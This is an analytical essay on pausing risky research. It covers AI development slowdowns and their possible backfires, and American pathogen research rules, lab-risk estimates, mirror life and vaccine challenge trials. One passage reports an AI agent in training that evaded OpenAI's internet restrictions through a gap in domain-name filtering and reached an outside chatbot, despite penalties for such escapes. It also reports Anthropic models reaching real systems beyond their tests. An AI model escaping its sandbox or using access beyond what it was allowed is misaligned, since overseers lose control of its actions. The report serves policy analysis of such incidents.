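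Whether a slowdown helps the leaders depends on its form. Suppose one company's best model scores 100 on some measure and a rival's scores 80. If a law lets each improve by at most 10% a year and both improve that much, they will score 110 and 88 a year later, and the rival will never catch up. If the law instead temporarily forbids scores above 100, the rival can catch up. It could also catch up if the limit on yearly improvement applied only to the most advanced models. Burry's objection is therefore strongest against a yearly limit that applies to everyone and weakest against a pause at the frontier.

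### OpenAI's two pauses

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. The next day, Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the whole industry to a motor race under a caution flag, when drivers must slow down and may not overtake. He noted that AI companies, unlike racing drivers, had no formal agreement to slow down or to stay in position.

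The second pause went further. On 20 September, an AI agent in a training run got around OpenAI's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. The company then stopped the training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). A Chinese newspaper report, 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), says that the agent's task was to look up information, and that after failing to reach search engines directly, it found a gap in the filtering of the system that translates website names into addresses. Automatic monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later.

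OpenAI blocked the route in two places and abandoned the training run. That run had already penalised this kind of escape and the agent had escaped anyway, so the company planned to start a new one with more measures to keep the model on task. ChatGPT and OpenAI's other public services kept running. The pause ended on 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Later that month the company said it would no longer give frontier models internet access during training, according to Campbell's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (2026).

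Anthropic took similar steps on a smaller scale. It reviewed more than 141,000 runs of its cybersecurity tests and disclosed three cases in which models had reached real computer systems outside the tests. 北京商报 reports that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work and paused nonessential training.

These pauses are good evidence that a leading company can stop, repair a specific fault and start again. They also undermine the claim that any halt in training must deprive the public of existing AI. But OpenAI lost little by pausing for 11 days, and it decided for itself when to resume. Nobody knows whether it would have stopped for a year, or for a danger that engineers could not trace to a gap in a filter. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) treats the ability to hold back development as separate from progress on safety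 itself. OpenAI's pause showed some of that ability, and the change to internet access was a small improvement in safety.

rahulxyz (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs*, points out that the AI companies that endorsed a slowdown went on to release models that appeared to beat their earlier ones, and concludes that people should ignore what these companies say about risk. A company can pause training its next model while still selling its last one, so the releases do not prove bad faith. But they do suggest that it is better to judge companies by what they stop doing than by what they endorse.

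Governments can also impose a pause. Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*, writes that in June 2026 the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for 20 days. That would be a precedent for a short official halt to sales, but not to research.

### How a longer pause could backfire

In his 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence, Bostrom lists 14 ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. They include recession, extremism and rules that add paperwork without reducing danger. He thinks the risks depend on who imposes the pause.

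| Kind of pause | What would end it | Main dangers, according to Bostrom |
|---|---|---|
| The leading company gives up some of its lead | A competitor catches up | Few, but the lead may be only a few months |
| One government imposes a moratorium | A political decision | Bureaucracy, a shift to military work, lasting too long |
| Governments agree on a worldwide ban | A joint decision | Cheating, permanent abandonment, a powerful enforcement system |

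OpenAI's pauses were closest to the first kind, so they provide little evidence about the dangers of the other two kinds, which are the ones most campaigners want.

#### It comes too early

If a pause comes before AI is dangerous, people may decide it was pointless and refuse a later one that matters more. Ignored warnings could do similar damage if no catastrophe follows. The 2023 open letter calling for a pause is a partial test of this. Developers ignored it and no catastrophe followed, yet three years later the heads of several leading companies still supported slowing down. One false alarm evidently did not make another call impossible, although it may have made some politicians more sceptical.

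The post *ai pause the case for asap* gives two replies. The first is that stopping AI development takes time, so a pause has to begin before development becomes dangerous. The second is that one pause would make another more likely. OpenAI's experience fits the second reply, since it paused twice within about five weeks. But both pauses were brief and private, and voters who had lived through a long, expensive national pause might be less willing to repeat it.

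#### The work moves abroad

Donald Trump and others object that China would overtake the United States during a pause. Sebastian Raschka calculates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available American models in early December. Epoch AI put the gap between openly available and closed models at six to seven months in cybersecurity. These figures leave out the stronger models that American companies keep for internal use. China's largest sites also have far less computing power. Epoch AI estimates that one has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, in Tennessee.

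If American developers stopped for six months and Chinese developers kept their present pace, the Chinese developers would go from three months behind to three months ahead. If they advanced at half that pace, the two countries would be level when the pause ended. A slower pace is plausible because developers who are behind learn from those ahead. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect millions of its model's answers as training material. It is unknown how much Chinese developers would slow without newer American models to copy.

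Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, accepts that the American lead is too short for a domestic slowdown to achieve much, but draws a different conclusion from Trump's. He thinks making superintelligence safe would take many years, so a deal with China is probably necessary. He argues that the United States should pause research as soon as possible, to gain time and show that it is serious, and then negotiate. If talks failed and China was determined to race, he thinks American developers should resume, but go no faster than they must to stay ahead.

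The plan is a gamble on China's response. Each month of waiting could use up a third of a three-month lead. TechRadar reports that Beijing dismissed the American calls in September. That dismissal was partly an objection to warnings about a Chinese lead, so it doesn't show how China would respond to an actual halt.

A single company could make a smaller gamble of the same kind by pausing alone. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, a reply to Scott Alexander's criticism of that idea, Irving (2026) proposes that a leading developer stop training more capable models, move the staff to safety and product work, and resume if others don't follow. The company could define the pause in terms of its own teams, which is much simpler than agreeing on a definition with competitors. Irving concedes that to decide when to resume, the company would have to judge from ambiguous signs whether its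 rivals were really slowing down, and that companies seldom act on evidence like that.

#### The work moves into the military

A civilian pause with an exemption for national security could shift AI research to the armed forces. Bostrom expects this to lead to more work on destructive uses, less public scrutiny and perhaps less competent safety research. Such exemptions are common; the European Union's AI Act, for example, does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

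A ban without an exemption could still fail if governments cheat. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention against biological weapons, which had no system of inspections, and then secretly built up an enormous programme to develop them. Training advanced AI is harder to hide than growing bacteria, because it currently needs large buildings full of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. The treaty drafts of 2025 rely on this by requiring owners to keep large collections of chips in monitored facilities. Bostrom agrees that an international ban with effective inspections might avoid the shift to military work. A moratorium by one country is more likely to lead to that shift, because there would be no foreign inspectors and the country would have a strong reason to exempt its own army.

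#### Computing power builds up

If chip factories and researchers keep working during a pause, developers may make a sudden leap when it ends. Suppose the computing power available for training triples each year. After a two-year pause, a company could train a model with nine times as much computing power as before. If better methods also made each unit of computation three times as productive every year, the effective increase would be 81-fold. Without a pause, developers would have reached the same level in smaller steps and could have studied the models in between.

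A short pause carries little of this danger, because at the same rate of growth, computing power increases by about 3% in 11 days. For a longer pause, regulators could raise the permitted limit in stages. Growth might also slow, because companies would buy fewer chips if they could not use them to train new models, although they would still need many to serve customers.

#### It never ends

wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, fears the opposite of a sudden leap. He argues that two forces drive AI forward: steady improvement in chips, and enormous investment that depends on the mood of the markets. A pause would break the momentum of that investment, and restarting it would be difficult. He expects a long AI winter, a period in which money and interest dry up, and considers never building superintelligence worse than a moderate risk of extinction.

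Katja Grace, an AI researcher, had taken the other side three weeks earlier in *Live disagreements with people around me* (Grace, 2026). She thinks there is little risk that AI development, once halted, would stay halted for an extremely long time, because people will not forget about AI if it is as useful as its supporters believe. She compares those who worry about this to someone on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames in case they can never get warm again. She also considers too little regulation a far greater danger than too much.

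Historical examples support both. The United States banned civilian supersonic flights over land in 1973, and no president ordered the ban's repeal until 2025. American regulators approved no new nuclear reactors between 1978 and 2012, and when companies then built two in Georgia, the cost rose from about $14 billion to more than $30 billion, partly because the industry had lost experience. But AI recovered after investors and governments lost interest in it in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s. During a pause today, AI companies would also still have products that earn money, which they mostly lacked in those downturns.

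Critics fear that a pause could cause an AI winter, and that computing power could build up during it and lead to a sudden leap in capabilities. Each outcome makes the other less likely. If investment collapsed, there would be fewer new chips to produce a leap, and if chips kept accumulating, developers would have a strong reason to restart. A critic can warn of either outcome but should not assume the worst case of both.

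Bostrom suggests another way a pause might become permanent. The people who decide when to end it will usually be neither very old nor very ill, so waiting a few more decades may always suit them. By the time those decades have passed, a new group with the same preference will have replaced them. He expects competition to prevent this unless a single developer or an international body controls the timing. An expiry date that legislators can extend only by a new vote would help, though they might keep voting to extend it.

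How much the danger matters depends on how bad permanent abandonment would be. Suppose a pause would reduce the chance of extinction from 10% to 7%. Someone who thinks that never building superintelligence is as bad as extinction should support the pause only if its chance of becoming permanent is below about 3%. For someone who thinks it is a twentieth as bad, the threshold is about 60%. Grace and wolajacy disagree about this probability, but even if they agreed on it, they could still disagree about a pause because their values differ.

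#### It needs heavy policing

A worldwide ban needs an authority strong enough to enforce it, and Bostrom warns that such an authority could push the world towards totalitarian government. Enforcement would be fairly easy at first, because only a few companies can afford the largest training runs and most of them use chips from a handful of suppliers.

Enforcing a ban would become harder the longer it lasted. If the computation needed for a given ability kept halving every eight months, then after five years developers could do with 5.5 × 10²¹ operations what takes 10²⁴ today, which is the limit in one of the 2025 treaty drafts. To prevent the same models, inspectors would have to lower the limit about 180-fold and watch universities and small firms as well as giant data centres. Yudkowsky and Soares would also ban research into better algorithms to slow this trend. To enforce that, inspectors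 would need to know what scientists are writing and discussing, whereas they can count chips without reading anyone's work.

The risk of oppressive enforcement is small for a pause of a year or two and much larger for one that lasts decades. During a longer pause, more computing power also builds up and more expertise is lost. Safety researchers get more time, but anyone who proposes a longer pause needs to explain what the researchers would learn in the later years that would justify the extra policing.

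## Judging limits on life-science research

Scientists and governments have paused or restricted some experiments on dangerous pathogens since 2012, so there is a longer record of the effects of such limits in biology than in AI. Longtermists have supported several of these limits. But the best-known scientific case for restricting this research is based only on deaths among people now alive, and one of its authors has also argued for speeding up vaccine trials.

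### What longtermists have backed and paid for

Longtermist funders and researchers have mainly asked for stricter review of experiments that could make a pathogen more dangerous, checks on orders for synthetic DNA, and a halt to work towards mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in all known living things.

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, has been the largest longtermist funder in this field. In 2017 it gave $16 million to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, whose director, Thomas Inglesby, had called for a moratorium on creating new pandemic pathogens in 2014. The grant therefore doesn't explain his position, though it gave his centre more money to promote such views. His colleagues don't all agree with him about regulation, and one of them, Gigi Gronvall, is among the sharpest critics of the current American rules. Open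 Philanthropy also supported the biosecurity programme of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which in 2024 launched an organisation that develops standards and free software for DNA screening, and it helped pay for the study behind the 2024 warning about mirror life.

DNA screening interferes least with research. Laboratories order custom DNA from commercial suppliers, which can compare each order with the genomes of dangerous organisms and check who is buying. If the suppliers' software flags 1% of orders and having an employee review each flagged order costs $100, screening adds an average of $1 per order.

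Screening fails if a malicious buyer finds just one careless supplier. In a 2023 test, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology sent disguised orders for parts of a dangerous virus to 38 suppliers, and 36 filled them. A 2024 American framework required federally funded scientists to buy from suppliers that screen orders. In May 2025 Donald Trump told officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, but the deadline passed without a new version.

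### American rules since 2011

The dispute over pathogen research began in late 2011, after two teams had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which virologists use to study human influenza. H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread from person to person. Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, describes how a federal advisory board first asked journals to leave out details that could help someone misuse the work. Publication, unlike a pause, cannot be undone, but in March 2012 the board changed its mind and recommended publishing revised versions in full, unanimously for one article and by 12 votes to 6 for the other.

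In 2013 the US health department set conditions for funding such experiments. Epstein thinks the most important is that the virus could plausibly arise in nature. Otherwise, the research itself would be the main source of danger from the virus, and scientists would be preparing for a disease that would probably never have existed without them.

In 2014, leading federal laboratories reported that they had shipped live anthrax by mistake, contaminated a mild bird flu with H5N1, and found forgotten vials of smallpox. That October, the government stopped new funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. Agencies could make exceptions for urgent work, and vaccine development and disease surveillance continued. The pause ended in December 2017, when the health department adopted a new review process. In *Proposed Changes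 to U.S. Policy on Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight and Implementation*, Inglesby and Lipsitch (2020) asked for more openness about these reviews, approval by senior officials, and a common international approach.

A broader policy followed in 2024 and did not require that the pathogen could arise naturally. It was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but on 5 May Trump ordered officials to replace it and suspend funding for experiments that might be dangerous.

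| Pause | Intended length | Actual length |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' voluntary pause, January 2012 | 60 days | About a year |
| Government funding pause, October 2014 | Until officials adopted a new policy | Three years and two months |
| Suspension of grants, May 2025 | Until a new policy, due within 120 days | The policy took over 14 months, and the suspension continued after it |

Two of these pauses ended, which is some evidence against the fear that a pause always becomes permanent. But each pause that had a time limit ran far past it. Someone judging a proposal for a six-month pause might do well to also estimate the harm it would do if it lasted two years.

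The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, replaced review with prohibition for the most dangerous work. Federal agencies may no longer fund an experiment if it meets both of these conditions:

- It aims at, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes. These include making a biological agent more harmful or transmissible, helping it resist drugs or immunity, widening the range of hosts it infects, and recreating an extinct one.
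- It could have "significant negative societal consequences", such as overwhelmed hospitals or large losses to agriculture.

Research that only might produce such an outcome goes to a single independent board, which should normally answer within 90 days. The policy does not forbid purely computational work, even the design of new pathogens, unless it involves foreign countries, institutions or people on a government list. It also bars federal money for research in those countries, but ending privately funded experiments would require further legislation or regulation.

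Agencies had until mid-November 2026 to publish detailed guidance, and universities have until mid-January 2027 to set up their own review committees. The 2025 suspension stays in force until the guidance and the new reviews are in place. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) is also rewriting its general safety rules. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), which closed on 19 October, proposed that the rules cover all biological hazards but require less paperwork for low-risk research.

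### Scientists' objections

In *Virology under the Microscope* (2023), Goodrum, Lowen and colleagues wrote on behalf of 156 virologists who feared that Congress would restrict their field after the COVID-19 pandemic. They accept that some experiments are too risky and that mechanisms should exist to prevent them. But they object that people use the term "gain of function" for any change that gives an organism a new ability, so that it covers bacteria that make human insulin, viruses that attack tumours, and crops that survive drought.

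*The American Academy of Microbiology discusses gain-of-function research of concern*, a 2023 workshop report by Casadevall, Imperiale and colleagues, says that such research makes up a very small fraction of biological research. The academy is part of the American Society for Microbiology, the field's main professional body in the United States. Supporters of limits agree with this estimate. If so, a precise ban would leave nearly all research alone, but most of the harm from a vague ban could fall on work that nobody meant to stop.

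#### Vague definitions

The 2026 policy is a good test of this objection. Its definition of a biological agent includes any microorganism that can cause disease in any living thing, or that can spoil food or materials. Earlier rules focused on listed agents or potential pandemics. Companies that develop antibiotics routinely study how bacteria become resistant to them, and resistance to a useful drug is one of the policy's seven outcomes. Whether such a study is banned, reviewable or unaffected depends on how an official interprets "substantial risk" and "significant negative societal consequences". A footnote adds that benefits to medicine should also count, but sets no threshold for them.

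Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports that the US government suspended 40 projects in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Officials also stopped some antibody research with no direct connection to a pathogen. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has campaigned for tighter rules since 2014, told reporters that the new policy might prove too strict or too lax. Gronvall thinks its purpose is to discourage all research on infectious disease.

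The penalties give institutions a reason to be cautious even when the rule probably doesn't apply. An institution that breaks its obligations can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. If a university received $500 million a year of this funding, the harshest penalty would cost it $2.5 billion. If a $500,000 project carried a 1 in 5,000 chance of that penalty, the expected loss would equal the whole grant. The university might reject the project even if its scientists thought it was almost certainly legal. The patients who might have benefited would never know, as with drugs that regulators delay.

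#### Lost vaccines, lost researchers and work abroad

Opponents also expect limits to weaken vaccine research and surveillance of new diseases, drive young scientists out of the field, and push experiments into countries with looser rules. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reports that specialists share the first worry and think the new policy will leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. It is too early to measure the policy's effect on preparedness, but there is evidence from an older set of rules.

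After the anthrax attacks of 2001, Congress passed laws tightening control over laboratories that keep certain dangerous organisms. *Pathogen Security* summarises the results of researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, who compared the number of scientific papers per million dollars of funding before and after the laws took effect.

| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million afterwards | Increase in cost per paper |
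|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacterium | 17 | 3 | 5.7-fold |
| Ebola virus | 14 | 6 | 2.3-fold |
| *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, not covered by the laws | 26 | 17 | 1.5-fold |

Research on the bacterium that the laws did not cover also became 1.5 times as expensive, so the laws cannot explain the whole change. Dividing the increases for the covered pathogens by 1.5 leaves a rise of about 3.7-fold for anthrax and 1.5-fold for Ebola. These figures may still overstate the laws' effect, because biodefence funding grew suddenly and some of it may have gone to projects that produce fewer papers per dollar.

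In this case, the field grew despite fears that it would empty. The total number of papers on both organisms rose and new researchers entered, because the extra funding outweighed the extra burden. However, CMU Portugal's *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Show that the USA PATRIOT Act* reports that the laws also restricted international collaboration. The rules of 2025 and 2026, by contrast, took money away from suspended projects. A young scientist whose grant has stopped for over a year has a stronger reason to leave than one who has to fill in more forms.

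The argument about work moving abroad has some force because one of the two disputed bird flu teams was already in the Netherlands. Its leader, Ron Fouchier, received money from both the European Union and the NIH, and American inspectors visited his laboratory every three years. If Washington stops paying for such work abroad, foreign governments can still fund it, and American officials may lose much of their influence over its safety. For that reason, an international group proposed in *Measures to strengthen international biosafety and biosecurity practices* that funders and scientific journals everywhere require a standard safety report. The journals' requirement would still affect researchers who can move abroad, because they want to publish in the same journals.

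### Why two risk estimates differ 40-million-fold

The main quantitative argument is about a single kind of experiment, the creation of influenza viruses that spread between mammals. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, estimated the number of deaths to expect from each year of such work in one laboratory:

expected deaths = chance of infection × chance of worldwide spread × share of people infected × share of those who die × world population

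One estimate of the deaths that laboratory-acquired infections could cause took its infection rate from American high-containment laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. These laboratories reported four worker infections in 2,044 laboratory-years, or 0.2% per laboratory per year. Models put the chance that one infection would start a pandemic at 5% to 60%. Past influenza pandemics infected 24% to 38% of the world's population, which was about seven billion when the estimate was made. The estimate used a death rate of 1% to 60% among infected people, with the upper figure roughly matching the rate in known human H5N1 cases.

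The lowest inputs give a 1 in 10,000 chance of a pandemic that kills 17 million people, or about 2,000 expected deaths a year. The article prints 2 million as the lowest toll, but its own inputs give 17 million. The highest inputs give 1.4 million expected deaths a year. Lipsitch and Inglesby call the calculation illustrative and list reasons it may be too high, including that containment may be better and that the altered virus may kill fewer than 1% of those infected.

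In *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, Fouchier replied that he estimated an accident at his Rotterdam laboratory would start an outbreak less than once in 33 billion years. The table uses his count of ten workers to show how the gap arises.

| Step | Fouchier's reason | How much it lowers the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Starting rate of infection | None of the recorded infections involved a virus, so the rate is below 1 in 70,000 worker-years | 14-fold |
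| Containment | Airtight cabinets, training and working in pairs | 10-fold |
| Vaccination | Prevents 65% of infections | 2.9-fold |
| Antiviral drugs | Prevent 80% of the remaining infections | 5-fold |
| Less virus released | Infected workers would be vaccinated and treated | 100-fold |
| Quarantine | Workers would meet one person instead of about 100 | 100-fold |
| Adaptation to ferrets | The virus would spread less well in people | 2-fold |
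| All steps together | | About 40 million-fold |

The two sides therefore barely disagree about the arithmetic. Most of the difference between their estimates comes from the steps for released virus and quarantine, which together account for a factor of 10,000. Fouchier calls his figures conservative, but he admits that nobody has measured how well individual safety measures work.

Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, dispute nearly every step of Fouchier's calculation. They point out that a record of no viral infections in 2,044 laboratory-years is compatible with a true rate of up to 3 in 2,044, which is not much lower than their own 0.2%. Counting by worker makes the rate look smaller because many people with permission to enter a laboratory spend little time there. When one federal institute counted hours worked, it found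 about one infection per 100 full-time years, hundreds of times Fouchier's starting rate. They also argue that Fouchier counts the benefit of vaccines twice, because the infection records already include many vaccinated workers. From clinical studies, they estimate that vaccination and treatment would make an infected worker five to eight times less infectious, not 100 times.

Their most important objection is that several safeguards fail together. Treatment and quarantine help only if someone notices the exposure. Suppose they reduce the chance of spread 10,000-fold when staff notice an infection, but staff miss one infection in ten. The average reduction is then about tenfold, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from missed infections. In several accidents in 2014, staff at a federal agency sent out live material that they believed was harmless, so people in the receiving laboratories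 had no reason to take special precautions.

A middle estimate starts from an infection rate of 3 in 2,044. It applies Fouchier's tenfold reduction for containment and his twofold reduction for ferret adaptation, but only a tenfold reduction for all treatment and quarantine. The chance of a pandemic is then between 1 in 2.7 million and 1 in 230,000 per laboratory-year. With Lipsitch and Inglesby's range of death tolls, the expected loss is between 6 and 7,000 lives a year. That is far below their highest estimate, but one laboratory's research would still need large benefits to make up for it.

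The consultancy Gryphon Scientific carried out a much larger assessment for the US government. According to the 2017 paper *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, the assessment put the yearly chance of an accidental pandemic from all American research of this kind at 0.002% to 0.1%. The paper doubles this to include deliberate misuse and multiplies it by four to include other countries, which gives 0.016% to 0.8% a year. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, one of the paper's co-authors, later ran Open Philanthropy's biosecurity grants.

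Fouchier notes that natural influenza pandemics occur roughly every 30 years, a yearly chance of 3.3%. Natural pandemics are therefore the larger danger, but that doesn't justify adding to the risk. If natural and laboratory pandemics were equally deadly, the research would have to reduce the harm from natural ones by between 0.5% and 24% to offset the risk it adds. A 0.5% reduction seems plausible for a whole field of research, but a 24% reduction would need strong evidence.

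The origin of COVID-19 could change these figures considerably. Goodrum and colleagues think the evidence favours natural transmission from animals, while Bahry (2023), in *Rational Discourse on Virology and Pandemics*, argues that a laboratory accident is also plausible. One laboratory-caused pandemic in half a century would suggest a rate of about 2% a year, more than twice the top of the range above. A laboratory origin would not show that altering viruses caused the pandemic, since a worker can also catch an unaltered virus while collecting or studying samples.

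### Can safer research provide the same benefits?

Lipsitch and Galvani (2014), in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, apply a test from the Nuremberg Code, a set of ethical rules for experiments on people. An experiment that endangers life must offer benefits large enough to justify the risk, and there must be no safer way to get them. *Gain-of-Function Research* points out that the code protects research subjects, not the general public. Lipsitch and his co-authors think the same principle should apply to both, which seems reasonable because the public, unlike research subjects, can't refuse to take part.

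Under this test, defenders of a dangerous experiment have to compare it with the best safe use of the same money and staff, which could go to other studies of influenza, better vaccines or surveillance. Suppose the experiment would save an expected 1,000 lives and the best safe use of its budget would save 900. The experiment's added benefit is then 100 lives, so an expected loss of 200 lives from accidents would be enough to rule it out. Estimates of the harm from delay need the same correction for substitutes.

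Goodrum and colleagues reply that the disputed research has already established, for example, that bird flu could become transmissible between mammals and that bat coronaviruses threatened people years before COVID-19. Bahry answers that this knowledge did not prevent the pandemic, and that none of the listed experiments that created or enhanced a potential pandemic pathogen had led to an approved medical product. He thinks the real value of such work is as basic research, which sometimes produces benefits nobody expects. Lipsitch and Inglesby had already addressed that defence, arguing that safer experiments can also produce unexpected benefits, so the possibility of such benefits gives no reason to prefer the dangerous ones.

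The best argument for this research is that it helps surveillance. If scientists know which genetic changes help a virus spread, they can look for those changes in wild viruses and respond early. American health officials have sent teams to Cambodia after finding such changes there. But Lipsitch and Inglesby see no evidence that these warnings have improved decisions, because nobody has yet identified a pandemic influenza strain in advance. A genetic change that matters in one strain can also have no effect in another. The 2009 pandemic virus lacked a change that experts regarded as a warning sign, so watching for that change might have drawn attention away from the virus.

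They also see a conflict in Fouchier's position. In 2011 he called his creation "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", but by 2015 he was arguing that a virus adapted to ferrets would probably spread poorly in people. Ferret experiments are of little use for spotting the next pandemic unless they predict what happens in people, in which case the virus is dangerous.

If a quarter of the viruses made this way were dangerous to people, the accident risk would be a quarter of the earlier estimate, but three out of four warnings based on the research would be false alarms. Fouchier can still say that scientists can learn general facts about how viruses travel through the air from ferrets, just as they do about immunity from mice. That is a fair scientific reason for the work, though a weaker one than preventing a pandemic.

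### The warning about mirror life

Many of life's molecules have two mirror-image forms, like a pair of gloves. The amino acids in the proteins of living things are nearly all left-handed, and the sugars in their DNA are right-handed. A mirror bacterium would have both reversed.

In December 2024, 38 scientists, including Inglesby and two Nobel laureates, warned in the journal *Science* against creating mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary bacteria. Immune systems recognise many invaders by the shape of their molecules and might fail to detect a mirror bacterium. Viruses and other microbes that keep ordinary bacteria in check might be unable to attack it. If it also found enough food, it could spread through the environment and infect people, animals and plants. The scientists thought such an organism was at least a decade away. One of them, Kate Adamala,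 had been working towards mirror cells and gave the project up.

This proposal is unusual because mirror organisms do not exist and few people need them. Mirror-image molecules could make good drugs, since the body breaks them down slowly, but chemists can already produce many of them without a living mirror cell. In the formula for the harm from a delay, the share of the benefit that depends on mirror organisms is therefore small. If creating them carried a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a billion people, they would have to save 100,000 lives that ordinary chemistry could not save, just to offset the expected deaths. Nobody has suggested how they might do so.

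Some scientists nevertheless object to a halt. They doubt that a mirror bacterium could feed itself, because most natural nutrients have the wrong handedness. Supporters of a halt reply that some nutrients have no handedness and that the bacterium could be engineered to use others. Neither side can test this directly without making a mirror bacterium, though researchers can study how immune systems respond to individual mirror molecules.

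Ting Zhu, a Chinese biochemist who builds mirror-image versions of biological machinery, objected to a broad ban in *Nature* in 2025, arguing that complete mirror organisms are a distant prospect and that such a ban could stop valuable research on molecules. The 2024 warning explicitly supported continued work on mirror-image drugs. But a mirror version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, would be useful for producing these drugs and would also be a large step towards a mirror cell. Banning only the complete organism would allow more research, but anyone who decided to break the ban would have less work left to do. Banning the mirror ribosome too would be safer but would block more useful research.

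A footnote in the 2026 US policy forbids funding for the "creation of mirror organisms". The policy does not mention mirror-image molecules or machinery, so researchers must guess whether work on a mirror-image ribosome counts as work that "could potentially" lead to an organism. Huxiu reports that no government has yet passed a law against mirror life and that scientists remain divided. Because the danger is probably years away, officials have time to define the limit more clearly. An early limit is also more practical because few companies or careers yet depend on the work.

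### When the same people wanted research to go faster

In a human challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test whether a vaccine or drug works. In an ordinary vaccine trial, they have to wait for participants to catch the disease by chance. Pfizer enrolled more than 43,000 people in its COVID-19 vaccine trial and based the main result on 170 cases.

In March 2020 Lipsitch, Nir Eyal and Peter Smith proposed challenge trials to get coronavirus vaccines approved sooner. Members of the effective altruism movement helped found 1Day Sooner, which campaigned for such trials and signed up tens of thousands of potential volunteers. Open Philanthropy later funded it. Many medical researchers were reluctant because doctors could not reliably cure a volunteer who became seriously ill and knew little about the disease's long-term effects.

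Lipsitch's support for these trials is consistent with his opposition to some virus experiments. Suppose 200 young volunteers each face a 1 in 10,000 risk of death. The expected loss is 0.02 lives, which a vaccine that prevents 1,000 deaths a day would offset by arriving two seconds sooner. The risk falls mainly on people who have agreed to it, and isolation keeps the infection from spreading. Creating a new pandemic virus exposes billions of people to risk without their consent. Someone who followed the precautionary principle strictly might reject both the trials and the virus experiments, since nobody could show in advance that either was safe.

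The first COVID-19 challenge trial began in Britain in March 2021. Researchers exposed 36 healthy young adults to the virus. Half developed a lasting infection, and none became seriously ill. British regulators had authorised the first vaccine three months earlier, so the trial could not speed up its authorisation. Its main use was to show how the disease develops in the first days after infection.

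## Choosing between slowing, steering and speeding up

Marc Lipsitch wanted scientists to stop creating new pandemic viruses and to test vaccines faster. In 2002 Nick Bostrom had proposed a similar combination as a general policy. He called it differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies and slowing dangerous ones instead of changing the pace of all technology. Other writers have since suggested further options between banning a technology and developing it at full speed, and the heads of OpenAI added another in November 2026.

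### Changing the order of inventions

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom conjectures that unless science stops, people will eventually develop every important technology that is possible. If he is right, a ban can only postpone a dangerous technology, but the order in which technologies arrive still matters. Suppose a cheap method of making deadly viruses will arrive in five years and a reliable defence in fifteen, and each year in between carries a 0.5% chance of catastrophe. The total risk is 4.9%. Bringing the defence forward by three years lowers it to 3.4%, and postponing the method by three years as well lowers it to 2%.

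In a 2022 paper, the biosecurity researcher Jonas Sandbrink and his colleagues described several kinds of protective technology. Some make a dangerous technology less harmful in itself, as when a reactor shuts down safely without power. Others limit its damage from the outside, as air filters do in an epidemic. Substitutes provide the same benefit more safely, as when chemists make mirror-image drugs without a living mirror cell. Governments can support all of these with grants, prizes and promises to buy the product, and can withhold money from the dangerous alternative.

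The main difficulty is that officials have to choose early. David Collingridge, a British writer on technology policy, pointed out in 1980 that a technology is easiest to steer while it is new, when people know least about its effects. By the time they know the effects, companies and customers depend on it. Karl Popper's followers would add that nobody can list the dangerous inventions in advance.

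### Defence without permission

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, answered Andreessen's manifesto in November 2023 with the essay *My techno-optimism*. He shares Andreessen's view of technology's record but treats superintelligent AI as an exception. He proposes d/acc as an alternative to e/acc, with the "d" standing for defensive, decentralised and differential, among other things.

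Buterin's argument is partly political. Where defence is easier than attack, he argues, people can protect themselves and have less need for a powerful ruler. His example is Switzerland, whose mountains helped it stay independent and self-governing. He therefore wants more work on air filtration, early detection of new diseases, software with mathematical proofs of its security, and systems that let users correct false claims online. This programme largely avoids the problem of enforcement, because people can adopt measures such as air filters without a treaty.

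The defences may come too late. In an update in January 2025, Buterin considered what to do if superintelligence were only a few years away. He would start by making the users, operators and developers of AI liable for harm. In case that proved too weak, he suggested a "soft pause" that could cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. Large AI chips would stop working unless they received signatures from three international bodies every week. The signatures would work for all chips or none, so the bodies could not shut down one country's chips and spare another's.

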